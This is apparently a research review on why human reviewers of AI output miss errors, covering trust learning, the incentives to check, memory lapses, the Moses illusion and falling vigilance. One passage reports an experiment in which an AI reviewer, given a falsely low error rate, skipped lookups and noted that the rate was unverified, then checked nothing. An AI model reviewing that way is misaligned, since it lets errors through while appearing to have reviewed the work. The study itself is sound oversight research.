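In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) reanalysed three experiments in which students classified ships, saw an automated aid's recommendation, learned the correct answer and then, after each ship, estimated the chance that the next recommendation would be right. They excluded 20 of the 260 students, who seemed not to be engaging with the estimates. The aid's reliability changed without warning. In one condition it switched between 95% and 55% every 40 ships, and in another it fell from 90% to 30% for 40 ships before recovering. The students' estimates followed these changes with a lag, and the latest result had a large effect on them.

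The researchers then compared several models of how the estimates changed. The simplest successful one was the delta rule, in which perceived reliability moves part of the way towards each new result:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate)

The result is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the speed of learning. A two-speed version did best in seven of the eight conditions. In this version, people keep a slow estimate and a fast one, and use the fast one only when the two are far apart.

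With rounded values in the range that Strickland and colleagues estimated (α of 0.03 and 0.4, and a switch when the gap exceeds 0.3), the model oddly predicts that one correct output can almost cancel the effect of a mistake. Suppose both estimates stand at 90% and the AI makes a mistake. The slow estimate drops to 87% and the fast one to 54%, so the person goes by 54%. If the next output is correct, the fast estimate recovers to 72% and the slow one rises to 88%. The two are now close enough for the person to go by 88%.

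Three models in which people sampled past experiences from memory generally did worse than the two-speed rule, but none of them used ACT-R's activation equation, so the comparison isn't a direct test of it. People also varied a lot. Among students whose results clearly favoured one model, a model with no learning fit best for between 7% and 47%, depending on the condition. Every student also learned after each ship whether the aid had been right, whereas a reviewer usually finds that out only by checking. A reviewer who stops checking therefore learns only about the AI errors that come to light some other way.

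*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured people's reliance on an AI tool by how much they bid to use it. The 577 participants first watched the tool draw ten diagrams, of which one, three or five were wrong. They then bid to use it themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

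Participants responded to the record, but weakly. Someone who believed the record and trusted their instructions to the tool would have bid about 45, 35 and 25 cents. Forgetting probably doesn't explain the weak response, because participants saw a summary of the tool's results before they bid. Doubts about their instructions, or a dislike of gambling, could have lowered the bids and reduced the differences between them.

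The experiment also varied whether the AI made its errors on easy or hard diagrams. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) studies the idea that people judge an AI too much by what is hard for humans. If they do, an error on an easy task should lower their opinion of the AI more than an error on a hard one. Anthis and colleagues expected this too, but bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that chance could explain. Errors on easy diagrams did lower people's general expectations of AI somewhat more. If the bids reflect how carefully people check, reviewers won't become much more careful just because an AI has failed at something simple.

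The closest evidence on how carefully people work is third-hand. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes Ethan Mollick's account of an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job applications. Recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a low-quality AI or none. This is consistent with the idea that a good record reduces checking, but it is unclear from the account whether the recruiters forgot that the AI could be wrong or decided that checking wasn't worthwhile.

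### Does memory explain the order effect?

In the coding-agent experiment, the catch rate was 50% straight after a visible failure but 9% (1 of 11) when a correct task came in between. We can use the activation and recall equations to test whether fading memory could explain this order effect.

Measured in tasks, the delay doubles from one to two, and doubling any delay lowers activation by 0.5 × ln 2, or 0.35. If the catch rate equals the probability of recall, a fall from 50% to 9% requires the log-odds of recall to drop by 2.3. The noise s would then have to be 0.35/2.3, or about 0.15. *Run ACT-R Simulation*, the help text of an online simulator, recommends values between 0.2 and 0.8. With s = 0.4, as in the earlier example, the catch rate should have fallen only to about 30%.

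Eleven cases are too few to confirm or refute the memory account, although the result appears to count against it. If the true rate were 30%, a group of eleven would produce one catch or none about 12% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for 1 in 11 runs from roughly 0.2% to 41%, and even that is too narrow because the eleven cases came from only six people. The apparent failure also depends on measuring the delay in tasks rather than time. If a participant started the next task two minutes after the failure and the intervening task took eight, the delay grew fivefold, and an s of 0.35 would be enough.

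The two-speed delta rule would produce a sharp drop after one success without special settings, so it fits the shape of the result better. But neither account explains why the catch rate fell below the 39% baseline.

Participants nearly always did some extra checking, so the decision to check can hardly explain the order effect. Dissanayake and colleagues report that checks after an intervening correct task were more likely to stay generic or to end before the participant understood the results. If memory played a part, it may have affected what people tested for.

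### Checking as a choice about costs

Many of the people in the same study said they had decided how much to check. One participant said they would check more on a high-stakes task, but "these tasks felt low stakes". Economists would expect even a reviewer with a perfect memory to check less when the stakes are low.

As an AI's errors become rarer, a careful reviewer finds fewer of them, so an employer has to pay more to keep the reviewer careful. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. A partly AI-generated summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative lists some ways an organisation might respond: delaying adoption of the AI, dropping human review and accepting occasional failures, or even choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

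Suppose an employer pays a reviewer a fee R for every output that is correct after review. A proper check catches 80% of errors and takes effort that the reviewer values at 50 cents. If a share p of the AI's outputs is wrong, checking raises the reviewer's expected pay by R × p × 0.8 per output, so it is worthwhile to the reviewer only if that amount is at least 50 cents.

| Share of AI outputs that are wrong | Fee per correct output needed to make checking pay |
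|---|---|
| 10% | $6.25 |
| 1% | $62.50 |
| 0.1% | $625 |

The employer pays that fee on nearly every output, since nearly all of them are correct whether or not anyone checks them. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that the cost of using bonuses for overall accuracy, random spot checks or payment for agreeing with other reviewers also grows without limit as p approaches zero, although it may grow much more slowly than in the table.

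The proposed solution is to deliberately make the AI wrong in a known share of cases and pay reviewers a bonus for catching those planted errors, or probes. With probes in 5% of outputs and a bonus of $12.50, the check in the example earns the reviewer an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $12.50, or 50 cents, however good the AI is. This works only if reviewers can't tell the probes from ordinary outputs. The proofs also assume that reviewers know the error rate and care only about pay and effort. Many real reviewers take pride in their work or fear the embarrassment of missing an error, but those motives may also weaken if they go years without an error to catch.

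Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, asks how long a reviewer should spend checking if the aim is to save time overall. In his model, the chance of having missed an error that is present falls exponentially as the search goes on. Let κ be the average time needed to find an error, R now the time needed to repair it, c the time it costs later if it gets through, and q the share of outputs that are wrong. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute of later trouble on average. That condition gives a break-even error rate and a best checking time:

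q† = κ/(c − R)

V* = κ × ln(q/q†), or zero if q is below q†

Lijo's example has κ = 5 minutes, R = 10 minutes and c = 600 minutes, which puts the break-even error rate at 0.85%.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Best checking time | Share of errors missed | Share of outputs that go out wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 42% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0 minutes | 100% | 0.5% |

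Under these assumptions, an ideally sensible reviewer misses 8% of errors from a poor AI and 42% from a better one. A rising miss rate is therefore no proof that anyone has become forgetful or complacent. (The share of outputs that go out wrong stays exactly constant only for this kind of search. Lijo found that it drifts under other detection curves.)

Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs drafted by another AI. Each brief held nine figures, and some contained one planted error. The reviewer's instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes lost and each missed error as 10 hours lost, so looking up all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of the briefs contained an error. When the reviewer knew the true error rate, it roughly followed this calculation. At a 2% error rate, it looked up nothing in three quarters of its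 reviews. At 5%, it looked up every figure in about half of them, and at 10% or more, it did so in all of them.

In another part of the experiment, 30% of the briefs were wrong, but Lijo told the reviewer that the error rate was 3%. The reviewer made 7.2 fewer lookups on average than when it had the true rate, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none. It corrected every error that its lookups exposed. A warning to treat the stated record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews with that warning, the reviewer noted that the 3% was unverified and then checked nothing.

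The reviewer here was one AI model following costs written into its instructions, so the result is poor evidence about how people behave. But each review ran in a separate session, with no earlier outputs to forget, so too much trust in a good record was enough to produce the misses.

The closest human result Lijo discusses comes from Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them got the answer right. Those who had GPT-4 and some training in using it took 26.2 minutes, and 60% were right. The consultants with GPT-4 may have trusted it too much or seen little reason to check an answer in an experiment. Lijo points out that the published data can't distinguish these explanations.

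### When skipping a check is reasonable

One view is that a reviewer can reasonably skip a check when the expected harm from a missed error is too small to justify the effort of looking for it. Checking an internal note for typos may not be worth the effort even if the AI makes many of them, but a command that deletes a customer database may be worth checking even if the AI is nearly always right.

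Knowing the error rate is harder. Finding no errors in 30 outputs rules out only error rates above about 9.5% at 95% confidence, even though it feels like a good record. To show that the rate is below the 0.85% in Lijo's example, someone would have to check 352 outputs and find no errors. If the checks catch only half of the errors, they would have to check about twice as many. They would also have to start again for a new kind of task, and probably for a new version of the AI.

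When the error rate is uncertain, overestimating it is safer than underestimating it. In the same example, a reviewer who thinks an AI with a 10% error rate is wrong only 1% of the time saves about 12 minutes of work per output but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra errors come back. Overestimating the error rate tenfold wastes only 7 minutes. Skipping checks can be sensible for a reviewer with a quota but leave everyone else worse off, because the reviewer loses time on every check while someone else usually has to deal with a missed error.

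### Telling forgetting from choice

It is hard to tell from ordinary review logs whether reviewers check less because their memory of the AI's last error has faded or because the run of correct outputs since then gives them good reason to trust it more. Both happen as the error recedes, so separating their effects would take an experiment.

| Change to the review | If reviewers forget | If reviewers choose |
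|---|---|---|
| Insert ten minutes of unrelated work | Less checking afterwards | No change |
| Remind reviewers of an old error they already know about | More checking | Little change |
| Announce that errors now cost more | Little change | More checking at once |
| Keep a running count of the AI's errors on the screen | Checking stops declining between errors | Little change, if reviewers already knew the rate |

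The unrelated work should be about as tiring as the review, because easier work would act as a rest and could improve attention. Researchers would also need to record whether each reviewer opened the relevant evidence for each output. They would need to know which earlier errors each reviewer noticed, because an error the reviewer did not notice can't fade from memory or influence a deliberate choice.

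People could well be weighing the effort of checking against its benefits sensibly, but using an error rate that their memory has distorted. Researchers could test this by asking reviewers to estimate the error rate before and after the unrelated work. If the estimate falls although reviewers have seen no new outputs, forgetting is contributing to their choice. If the estimate stays the same and they still check less, something other than their beliefs about the AI has changed, and tiredness would be the first thing to rule out.

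## Remembering what to check for

Many participants in the coding-agent experiment were willing to check, but they apparently didn't think of the test that would have exposed the silent defect.

Even a willing reviewer's memory can fail in several ways. Suppose a doctor reviews AI-drafted letters and has been told to confirm the dose whenever a letter mentions a blood thinner. The doctor might read the drug's name without remembering the instruction. They might remember the instruction but forget that the right dose depends partly on the patient's kidney function. Or they might know that the patient takes rivaroxaban but read "apixaban" in the letter without noticing that it is a different drug. A timely reminder to confirm the dose would help in the first case, but it wouldn't help the doctor remember the role of kidney function or tell the two drugs apart.

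### Forgetting to look

Prospective memory means remembering to do something later. *Are subjective sleepiness and sleep quality related to prospective memory?* divides it into two components. The prospective component is remembering that there is something to do, and the retrospective component is recognising the event that calls for it. People can also respond correctly by guessing. The share of events someone responds to therefore doesn't show which component failed when they missed one.

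In 2004, Rebekah Smith and Ute Bayen published a model that separates remembering an extra task from recognising when to do it. In the usual experiment, participants judge whether the colour of each word matches colours they have just seen, and press a different key whenever one of a few memorised target words appears. The model, a multinomial processing tree, lays out the mental steps that could lead to each response and gives each step a probability. In the version used in *Nighttime sleep benefits the prospective component of prospective memory*, P is the probability that the person remembers the extra task, M the probability that they can tell whether the word is a target, and g the probability that they guess "target" when they can't tell. There are four possible paths through the tree for a target word.

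| What happens when a target word appears | Probability | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Remembers the extra task and recognises the word | P × M | Target key |
| Remembers the task, doesn't recognise the word, guesses "target" | P × (1 − M) × g | Target key |
| Remembers the task, doesn't recognise the word, guesses "not a target" | P × (1 − M) × (1 − g) | Colour answer |
| Doesn't remember the task | 1 − P | Colour answer |

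Three more parameters govern the colour answer. The person detects a match with probability C₁ and a mismatch with probability C₂, and otherwise guesses "match" with probability c. For an ordinary word, the only path to the target key is to remember the task, fail to recognise that the word is not a target, and guess wrongly. Let H be the share of target words that get the target key, and F the share of other words that get it:

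H = P × [M + (1 − M) × g]

F = P × (1 − M) × g

Subtracting F from H leaves P × M, and dividing F by g gives P × (1 − M). Adding those two results gives P, and M follows:

P = H − F + F/g

M = (H − F)/P

The same calculations could work for a review with a similar structure. Suppose two reviewers label each step an AI agent takes as "useful" or "not useful", and must press "escalate" if the step touches customer data. One step in ten touches customer data, so g is set to 0.1.

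| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-data steps escalated (H) | 60% | 60% |
| Other steps escalated (F) | 1% | 3% |
| Remembers to look (P) | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Can tell which steps count (M) | 0.86 | 0.66 |

Both reviewers miss 40% of the steps they should escalate. Reviewer A often forgets to check for customer data, so a reminder would help. Reviewer B usually remembers to check, but probably needs a clearer definition of customer data.

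These estimates depend on g. Smith and Bayen's full model has seven parameters, with separate values of M for targets and non-targets, and *I Won't Forget to Do It If It's Important* notes that many sets of values would fit the same data equally well. Researchers therefore treat the two Ms as equal and fix the guessing rates by assuming that people guess "target" about as often as they think targets appear. That assumption is reasonable in a laboratory, but a reviewer may have no idea how common the steps in question are. If Reviewer A guessed "escalate" only 5% of the time, P would be 0.79 instead of 0.69.

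Psychologists disagree about what makes an intention come to mind. Smith argues that people must keep some attention on looking for the event. *Automaticity and Control in Prospective Memory* (Gilbert, Hadjipavlou and Raoelison, 2013) presents a computer model of the rival view, in which seeing the event can trigger the action by itself, although deliberate monitoring makes this more likely. If the rival view is right, a doctor who sees the name of a blood thinner could remember to check the dose without any effort. But nothing on the page would remind the doctor to look for allergies that had been left out.

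The closest thing to a test in realistic monitoring work is "Prospective Memory in an Air Traffic Control Simulation" (2011), by Shayne Loft, Smith and Adella Bhaskara. Participants accepted aircraft into their sector, handed them over and watched for conflicts. For certain aircraft, they had to remember to replace the routine action with a different one. A panel listing those aircraft and the special action didn't help when it stayed on the screen. When it flashed as one of the aircraft needed accepting, people forgot less often and also did better at their other tasks. A permanent notice that AI can make mistakes resembles the panel that stayed on the screen, though nobody seems to have run this comparison on people reviewing AI output.

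The timing of the reminder might matter within a session too. Zhang, Tang and Liu (2017), in *The Effect of Task Duration on Event-Based Prospective Memory*, gave 223 students the colour task and separately varied the delay from the instruction to the start of the task and the delay from the start to the first target word. Each delay lasted 3, 6 or 9 minutes. The same design could show whether reviewers forget a briefing before the session begins or while they are absorbed in the work.

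### Thinking of the right test

A reviewer who remembers to check still has to think of the right test. In *Verification Learning Theory*, Trattner (2026) proposes that people retain such tests mainly by carrying out checks themselves. The paper is an October 2026 preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and it contains simulations but no data from people. It concerns how well people judge claims months later, without an AI. Applying it to missed errors means assuming that people who can recall a test on their own will also recall and use it when an AI's answer is in front of them.

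Trattner's main example is a claim that a sports drink helps people who rarely exercise, when the only evidence is a trial in trained athletes. The useful rule is that a finding may not hold for people unlike those studied. In the theory, an AI gives a verdict on each claim, the person responds, and then a correct explanation from another source states the rule.

The process begins with perceived reliability. Someone who has been told that the AI is right on a share ρ₀ of claims, and has then seen m correct verdicts out of n, believes its reliability to be:

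perceived reliability = (κρ₀ + m)/(κ + n)

The number κ is how many verdicts the original statement counts for in that person's estimate. A warning loses its effect if no errors follow. For example, if people hear that the AI is wrong on 20% of claims, give that statement the weight of 10 verdicts and then see 24 correct ones, their estimate of the AI's accuracy rises from 80% to 94%.

Perceived reliability then affects the probability of a check:

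q = T + (1 − T) × h

T is 1 if the task requires the person to apply the rule, and 0 if they can copy the AI's verdict instead. h is the chance that they check anyway when copying is possible. It falls as the AI seems more reliable or checking takes more effort, and it rises with people's confidence in their own judgement.

Each check strengthens the rule. The strength A follows a version of the activation equation:

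A = ln(e^β + Σ wⱼ(t − tⱼ)^−dⱼ)

β is the rule's strength before practice, t − tⱼ is the time since the j-th practice claim, and dⱼ is how fast the memory trace from that claim fades. A trace fades faster if the rule was still fresh when it formed, so the effect of spaced practice lasts longer. The weight wⱼ is 1 if the person made the check, even unsuccessfully, and a small fraction ε if they read the explanation without checking. Suppose ε is 0.2 and someone practises a rule on eight claims. Checking all of them adds 8 units of weight. Checking 16% of them adds about 2.6 units, about half of which come from reading explanations for the unchecked claims.

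Finally, the person meets a new claim and may retrieve the rule. The probability of retrieval rises with A, following the same formula as for recalling an AI error. Retrieving the rule makes the right response more likely, but the person can still accept a wrong claim because it sounds plausible.

Trattner simulated this process with 1,000 sets of parameter values. For each set, simulated people practised three rules on 24 claims over three weekly sessions and took a test 90 days later.

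| Practice condition | Claims checked | Median gain on the later test, in percentage points (10th to 90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict can be copied; AI always right and said to be | 16% | Baseline |
| Verdict can be copied; AI said to err but never does | 40% | 2.4 (0.6 to 7.7) |
| Verdict can be copied; AI errs as often as stated | 57% | 3.6 (0.9 to 10.4) |
| Task requires the check | 100% | 5.8 (1.3 to 13.9) |

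The results come out in this order because of how Trattner built the model, but their sizes depend on the parameter ranges. The gains almost vanish if people learn nearly as much from explanations alone as from checks.

The theory's boldest prediction is that people who have been told an AI makes mistakes will later judge better than people who trust it completely, even if both groups saw the same verdicts, all of them correct. The warning should make no difference if the task already requires the check. Spending longer on a task without applying the rule shouldn't help either, and practising one rule shouldn't improve the use of another. Trattner uses the term "accuracy paradox" for the possibility that people learn less from an AI that is always right than from one that makes mistakes.

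Under the closest rival theory, doubt also makes each check more thorough, or makes people read the explanation more carefully. Both theories predict that doubt helps when people can copy the AI's verdict. To separate them, researchers could make every participant do the check but tell only half of them that the AI sometimes errs. If the warned group later scored better, the result would favour the rival theory.

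That experiment would need many people. In the simulation, the warned group was only 0.9 points ahead even when doubt doubled the amount people learned from each check. Trattner estimates that it would take about 530 people per group to rule out a difference of more than 2 points, and about 2,100 per group to rule out more than 1 point, so even the larger study could miss a doubling. Cutting practice from eight claims per rule to three would raise the expected difference to 2.2 points, because people would have more left to learn.

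Some parts of the theory already look doubtful. Its formula for perceived reliability gives every verdict equal weight, so after the 24 correct verdicts above, one mistake would lower the estimate by less than three points. The students in Strickland and colleagues' study reacted much more strongly to the latest result. People might therefore resume checking sooner after an error than the model predicts, and perhaps stop sooner as well.

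A bigger problem is that the model doesn't explain how reviewers work out which rule each claim calls for. That may have been the hard part of the coding-agent experiment, where only one participant in twelve caught the error with back-to-back classes. The theory also assumes that a correct explanation follows every claim, but reviewers may never learn that they missed something. For now, Trattner leaves everyday oversight outside the theory's scope.

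If the theory does carry over, Lijo's break-even calculation underestimates the harm of skipping a check, because it leaves out the check's effect on the reviewer's memory. Skipping one check on a harmless memo would hardly matter, but a reviewer who copied verdicts for a year might no longer be able to do the checks when an important one came along.

### Whether relying on AI erodes the skill

There is some evidence that people learn less when an AI does the work, but less evidence that they lose skills they already had. In a study by Rani and colleagues (2026), which Trattner cites, people judged claims more accurately while talking to an AI, but their unaided accuracy on new claims fell over four weeks. The study had no comparison group, so the AI may not have caused the decline.

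Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to the reviewer's: spotting growths during colonoscopies at Polish centres. Before the centres introduced an AI that points out growths, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without the AI. Doctors may have come to depend on the AI to draw their attention to growths. But the researchers did not assign the AI at random, and a change in the patients or the workload could have produced some of the drop.

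Other studies mostly measure how well people do the work themselves, which is a different skill from spotting someone else's mistakes. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, school students who practised maths with an unrestricted chatbot did worse on a later exam than students who practised without one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the problem. Wiles and colleagues reported that consultants who had used GPT-4 for data science knew no more afterwards than those who had used ordinary online resources, which suggests they missed a chance to learn rather than lost a skill. Shen and Tamkin's preprint on programmers learning an unfamiliar library comes closer to measuring error-spotting. Those who had AI help fell furthest behind on the debugging questions in a later quiz. But these programmers were new to the library, and it is unclear whether experienced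 reviewers would lose an ability built up over years.

### Accepting a near match

Reviewers can miss an error even when they know the right fact and read carefully. The standard demonstration is the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Most people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that in the original 1981 experiments by Erickson and Mattson, people fell for such questions 52% of the time, even though they knew the right facts and had been warned that some questions would be faulty. Nobody was fooled when the question named Nixon instead of Moses.

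Lynne Reder and Gail Kusbit worked through the possible explanations in 1991, and *Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996) summarises the results. People found it easier to ignore the faults in questions and answer what the questioner meant than to spot the faults, which counts against the idea that they notice the mistake but politely overlook it. They spent at least as long reading the wrong word when they missed the error as when they caught it, which ruled out skipping. Studying the correct facts beforehand made people faster and more accurate at answering but no better at spotting the faults, which suggests that trouble retrieving the facts wasn't the cause either.

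Reder and Kusbit concluded that people accept a partial match between what they read and what they remember. Kamas and colleagues argue that this habit is usually useful, because people rarely encounter a fact in the exact words in which they learned it. A reader who insisted on an exact match would struggle with ordinary paraphrase.

Budiu and Anderson, in *Interpretation-Based Processing*, implemented the idea as an ACT-R model. The model processes a sentence phrase by phrase and searches for the known fact with the highest activation. After "animals of each kind", that might be the fact that Noah took two of each onto the ark. When the model reaches "Moses", it compares him with Noah, who has the same role in the stored fact. If the two are similar enough, activation spreading from "Moses" raises that part of the fact above a threshold, and the model continues to the next phrase. Otherwise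 it searches for another fact, and if it abandons the search, it records a "bug". If it has recorded any bugs by the end of the question, it classifies the question as faulty.

In the experiment Budiu and Anderson modelled, people missed 46% of closely related substitutions and 29% of more distant ones, such as Adam for Noah. The model missed 55% and 24%. It measures similarity by how words occur together in a large collection of texts, and small differences in similarity change its results a lot. It misses 7% of wrong words at a similarity of 0.28, 40% at 0.38, and 68% at 0.48. However, Budiu and Anderson found a correlation of only 0.33 between the similarity of individual word pairs and how often people missed them, so similarity accounted for about 11% of the variation. The model explains why people tend to miss closely related wrong words, but it would be a poor guide to which errors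 a reviewer will miss.

Trying harder doesn't help much. Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 98 students a multiple-choice version that always included "can't say" as an option, and the students still chose the answer that fitted the faulty question 49% of the time. (Some didn't know the facts, since other students from the same university got only 70% of them right.) In later experiments, winning or losing money for their answers reduced the illusion only slightly. Paying reviewers for the errors they catch may well lead to more checks, but this evidence suggests it won't do much to help them catch near matches.

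Kamas and colleagues tested several ways of drawing attention to the wrong word. In one experiment they printed it in capitals, and in another they first asked about something that set it apart, such as which sea Moses parted. The last two columns below show d′ and c, calculated for this report from their pooled results, with "can't say" counted as a rejection.

| Help given | Faulty questions caught | Sound questions called faulty | d′ | c |
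|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capitals | 53% | 4% | 1.83 | 0.84 |
| Key word in capitals | 66% | 6% | 1.97 | 0.57 |
| Unrelated question first | 47% | 4% | 1.68 | 0.91 |
| Question about a distinguishing feature first | 59% | 3% | 2.11 | 0.83 |

Capitals mostly made people more willing to call a question faulty. If the criterion had stayed at 0.84, the rise in d′ would have raised the catch rate only from 53% to about 56%. The question about a distinguishing feature improved people's ability to tell faulty questions from sound ones more than capitals did. With false-alarm rates this low, rounding alone could shift d′ noticeably, but Kamas and colleagues found the same pattern when they used a different method to calculate each person's sensitivity and bias. Highlighting a drug's name may therefore help a reviewer less than asking what the drug does.

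This evidence comes from trivia questions and made-up sentences, but there are good reasons to expect the same problem with AI output. Language models produce words that fit their context, so a wrong word will often be closely related to the right one, like the name of a drug from the same class. Speckmann and Unkelbach also note that people fall for the illusion less when a text is harder to read, and AI prose is usually easy to read. Experts fall for it less often, so specialist reviewers may miss fewer of these errors.

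A shared surname can be enough to make people miss an error. In *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions*, people usually accepted a question about what Louis Armstrong said when he first set foot on the moon, despite knowing that he was a jazz musician. A reviewer could miss an invented reference under a real researcher's surname in the same way.

A similar illusion occurs across sentences. *When Context Misleads* (2026) describes a Dutch study in which people read short, incoherent texts as if they made sense. The illusion was clear in their eye movements but weaker when they had to judge whether the texts were acceptable. If that holds for AI output, reviewers may catch more contradictions when asked directly whether two passages agree.

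Researchers have tried these traps on language models. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) gave ChatGPT and another model 54 Moses-type questions, and *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) tested whether models accept false assumptions slipped into political text. But no published experiment seems to measure the illusion in people reading AI-written text. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could have people review AI answers that contain a near miss, then test the reviewers on the facts and count only the errors they knew enough to catch.

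Reading an error can also change what people remember. In an unpublished experiment that Kamas and colleagues describe, people who had seen a question containing the wrong name later gave that name as the correct answer 13.8% of the time, compared with 2.7% for people who had seen the right name and 3.3% for those who had seen neither. For the trickier questions, the rate was 21.5% after the faulty version and about 5% otherwise. The effect lasted at least several minutes, though Kamas and colleagues expected it to fade. Until it does, a doctor who has missed "apixaban" on the first page of a letter might be more likely to miss it on the second.

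## How attention falls during long review sessions

A reviewer who is willing to check and knows what to look for may still miss an error after two hours that they would have caught in the first ten minutes. Psychologists call this fall in detection over time the vigilance decrement. They have studied it since the 1940s, but mostly in people watching or listening for simple signals, so it is uncertain how much of their work applies to people reading AI output.

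### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircrews used radar to search for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. The operators were well trained and clearly motivated, but they missed more signals the longer they watched, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

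*Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, by Shalev, describes the test that Mackworth devised and reported in 1948. People watched a pointer move around a blank white dial, one step per second. The pointer skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred movements, and they had to report each skip.

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Watching without a break for up to two hours | More misses after the first half hour, with no recovery |
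| Two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them | Full recovery after the break |
| Two hours while also waiting for telephone instructions; after an hour, one message urged people to try harder | Worse overall, but a sharp improvement after the message |
| Two hours with a second display, and a warning to expect more signals at a certain point | No effect |

According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, detection fell by about 10% after half an hour and then more gradually, a smaller decline than the finding's fame suggests. Mackworth thought detection fell because nobody told people whether their reports were right, and he found that such feedback could reduce or even prevent the decline. Most reviewers of AI output don't get prompt feedback on their misses either.

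### How soon detection falls, and how far

In later experiments, the decline usually ended within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happened in the first 15. In very demanding tasks, it can start within a few minutes. If review followed the same pattern, cutting a session from three hours to two would do little good, because most of the decline would already have happened.

Much of this timetable comes from Warren Teichner's work. His *Predicting Human Performance III* (1972) combined 37 studies of simple visual signals. When people didn't have to follow a moving signal, their performance fell quickly but only slightly, with nearly all of the drop in the first 35 minutes or so. The drop was larger for moving signals, which he attributed to tired eyes. Mackworth's pointer was a moving signal, so some of the decline Mackworth found, which is among the best known in the field, may have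 had little to do with attention.

None of the available studies met Teichner's original standards, so he had to relax them to have anything to analyse. Many researchers had given people too little practice, or had averaged detection over periods of 10 to 30 minutes, which hides the steepest part of the fall. He also noted that detection seemed less likely to decline in complex tasks than in simple ones.

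### Why attention might fall

Four of the main theories make different predictions about what should help.

| Theory | Why detection falls | What should make it worse | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource depletion | Monitoring uses up a limited supply of mental energy | A harder or faster task | Rest |
| Mindlessness | The task becomes routine and people stop thinking about it | A more monotonous task | Variety |
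| Opportunity cost | Other uses of attention come to seem more worthwhile | Low stakes, or something better to do | Higher stakes |
| Resource control | People keep their mental capacity but lose control over where it goes, so their thoughts wander | More time on the task | A renewed reason to concentrate |

David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek (2015) proposed the resource-control theory. They argue that people's minds wander by default, and that keeping attention on a task takes control that weakens over time. Robert Kurzban and colleagues (2013) proposed the opportunity-cost theory, in which the feeling of effort is a sign that a person could use their attention for something more valuable.

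People did better after Mackworth's telephone message, but this doesn't necessarily contradict resource depletion. A few words of encouragement can't replace lost energy, but people might have had some in reserve. They had also done worse while waiting for the call, so they may have improved partly because they stopped listening for the telephone.

In an experiment by Michael Esterman and colleagues (2016), people started with $18 and did a demanding 10-minute attention task. In one version, each error cost them a little money, and their performance declined as usual. In the other, they could lose the whole $18 on a single target near the end, and their performance declined less. Simple depletion theory can't easily explain why the threat of a large loss would preserve energy, but opportunity-cost and resource-control theories can. However, the threat helped most when people did that version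 second, so practice may have played a part.

The theories also disagree about how difficulty affects attention. If monitoring drains energy, a harder task should produce a steeper decline, but if monotony causes the decline, a harder task might help. In 1984, Joel Warm and colleagues showed people pairs of digits. Detection fell over time when people looked for pairs whose digits differed by no more than one, but rose when the digits also had to add up to between 4 and 14. Another group couldn't reproduce the rise. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes similarly conflicting results on the number of displays. Detection declined from the first signal when people watched three displays at once, but declined little or not at all when others watched between 6 and 36 sources for hours.

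Overload and boredom may cause different failures of attention, so a theory based on only one kind would not explain the other. Buckley (2016) compared a reaction-time test, a tracking task and a combination of the two. People had more attention lapses on the combined task than on the reaction-time test (a median of 15 compared with 3), but they were more likely to fall asleep briefly during the monotonous tracking task.

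*A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) calls resource depletion the most popular account, but "qualitative and vague". Without a measure of how much energy a person has left, researchers can use depletion to explain almost any result afterwards, which is partly why the theory has survived many results that seem to contradict it. The evidence that incentives help makes depletion unlikely to be the only cause, but doesn't rule it out as one of several.

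### Three causes of the same drop

Researchers need to know how reviewers' judgements have changed before asking why attention falls. A reviewer might catch fewer errors because they more often fail to process the output at all (lapses), because they need stronger evidence before flagging an error (a higher criterion), or because they are less able to tell errors from correct output (lower sensitivity).

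Suppose a reviewer starts with d′ = 2 and c = 0 for ordinary errors, and so catches 84% of them and wrongly rejects 16% of correct outputs. The reviewer also sees some faint errors (d′ = 1) and some blatant ones (d′ = 4), and uses the same cut-off for everything. The table shows three ways this reviewer could get worse, assuming they accept every output they see during a lapse.

| What changes | Correct outputs rejected | Faint errors caught | Ordinary errors caught | Blatant errors caught |
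|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16% | 50% | 84% | Over 99% |
| The reviewer lapses on 20% of outputs | 13% | 40% | 67% | 80% |
| The criterion rises to 0.5 | 7% | 31% | 69% | 99% |
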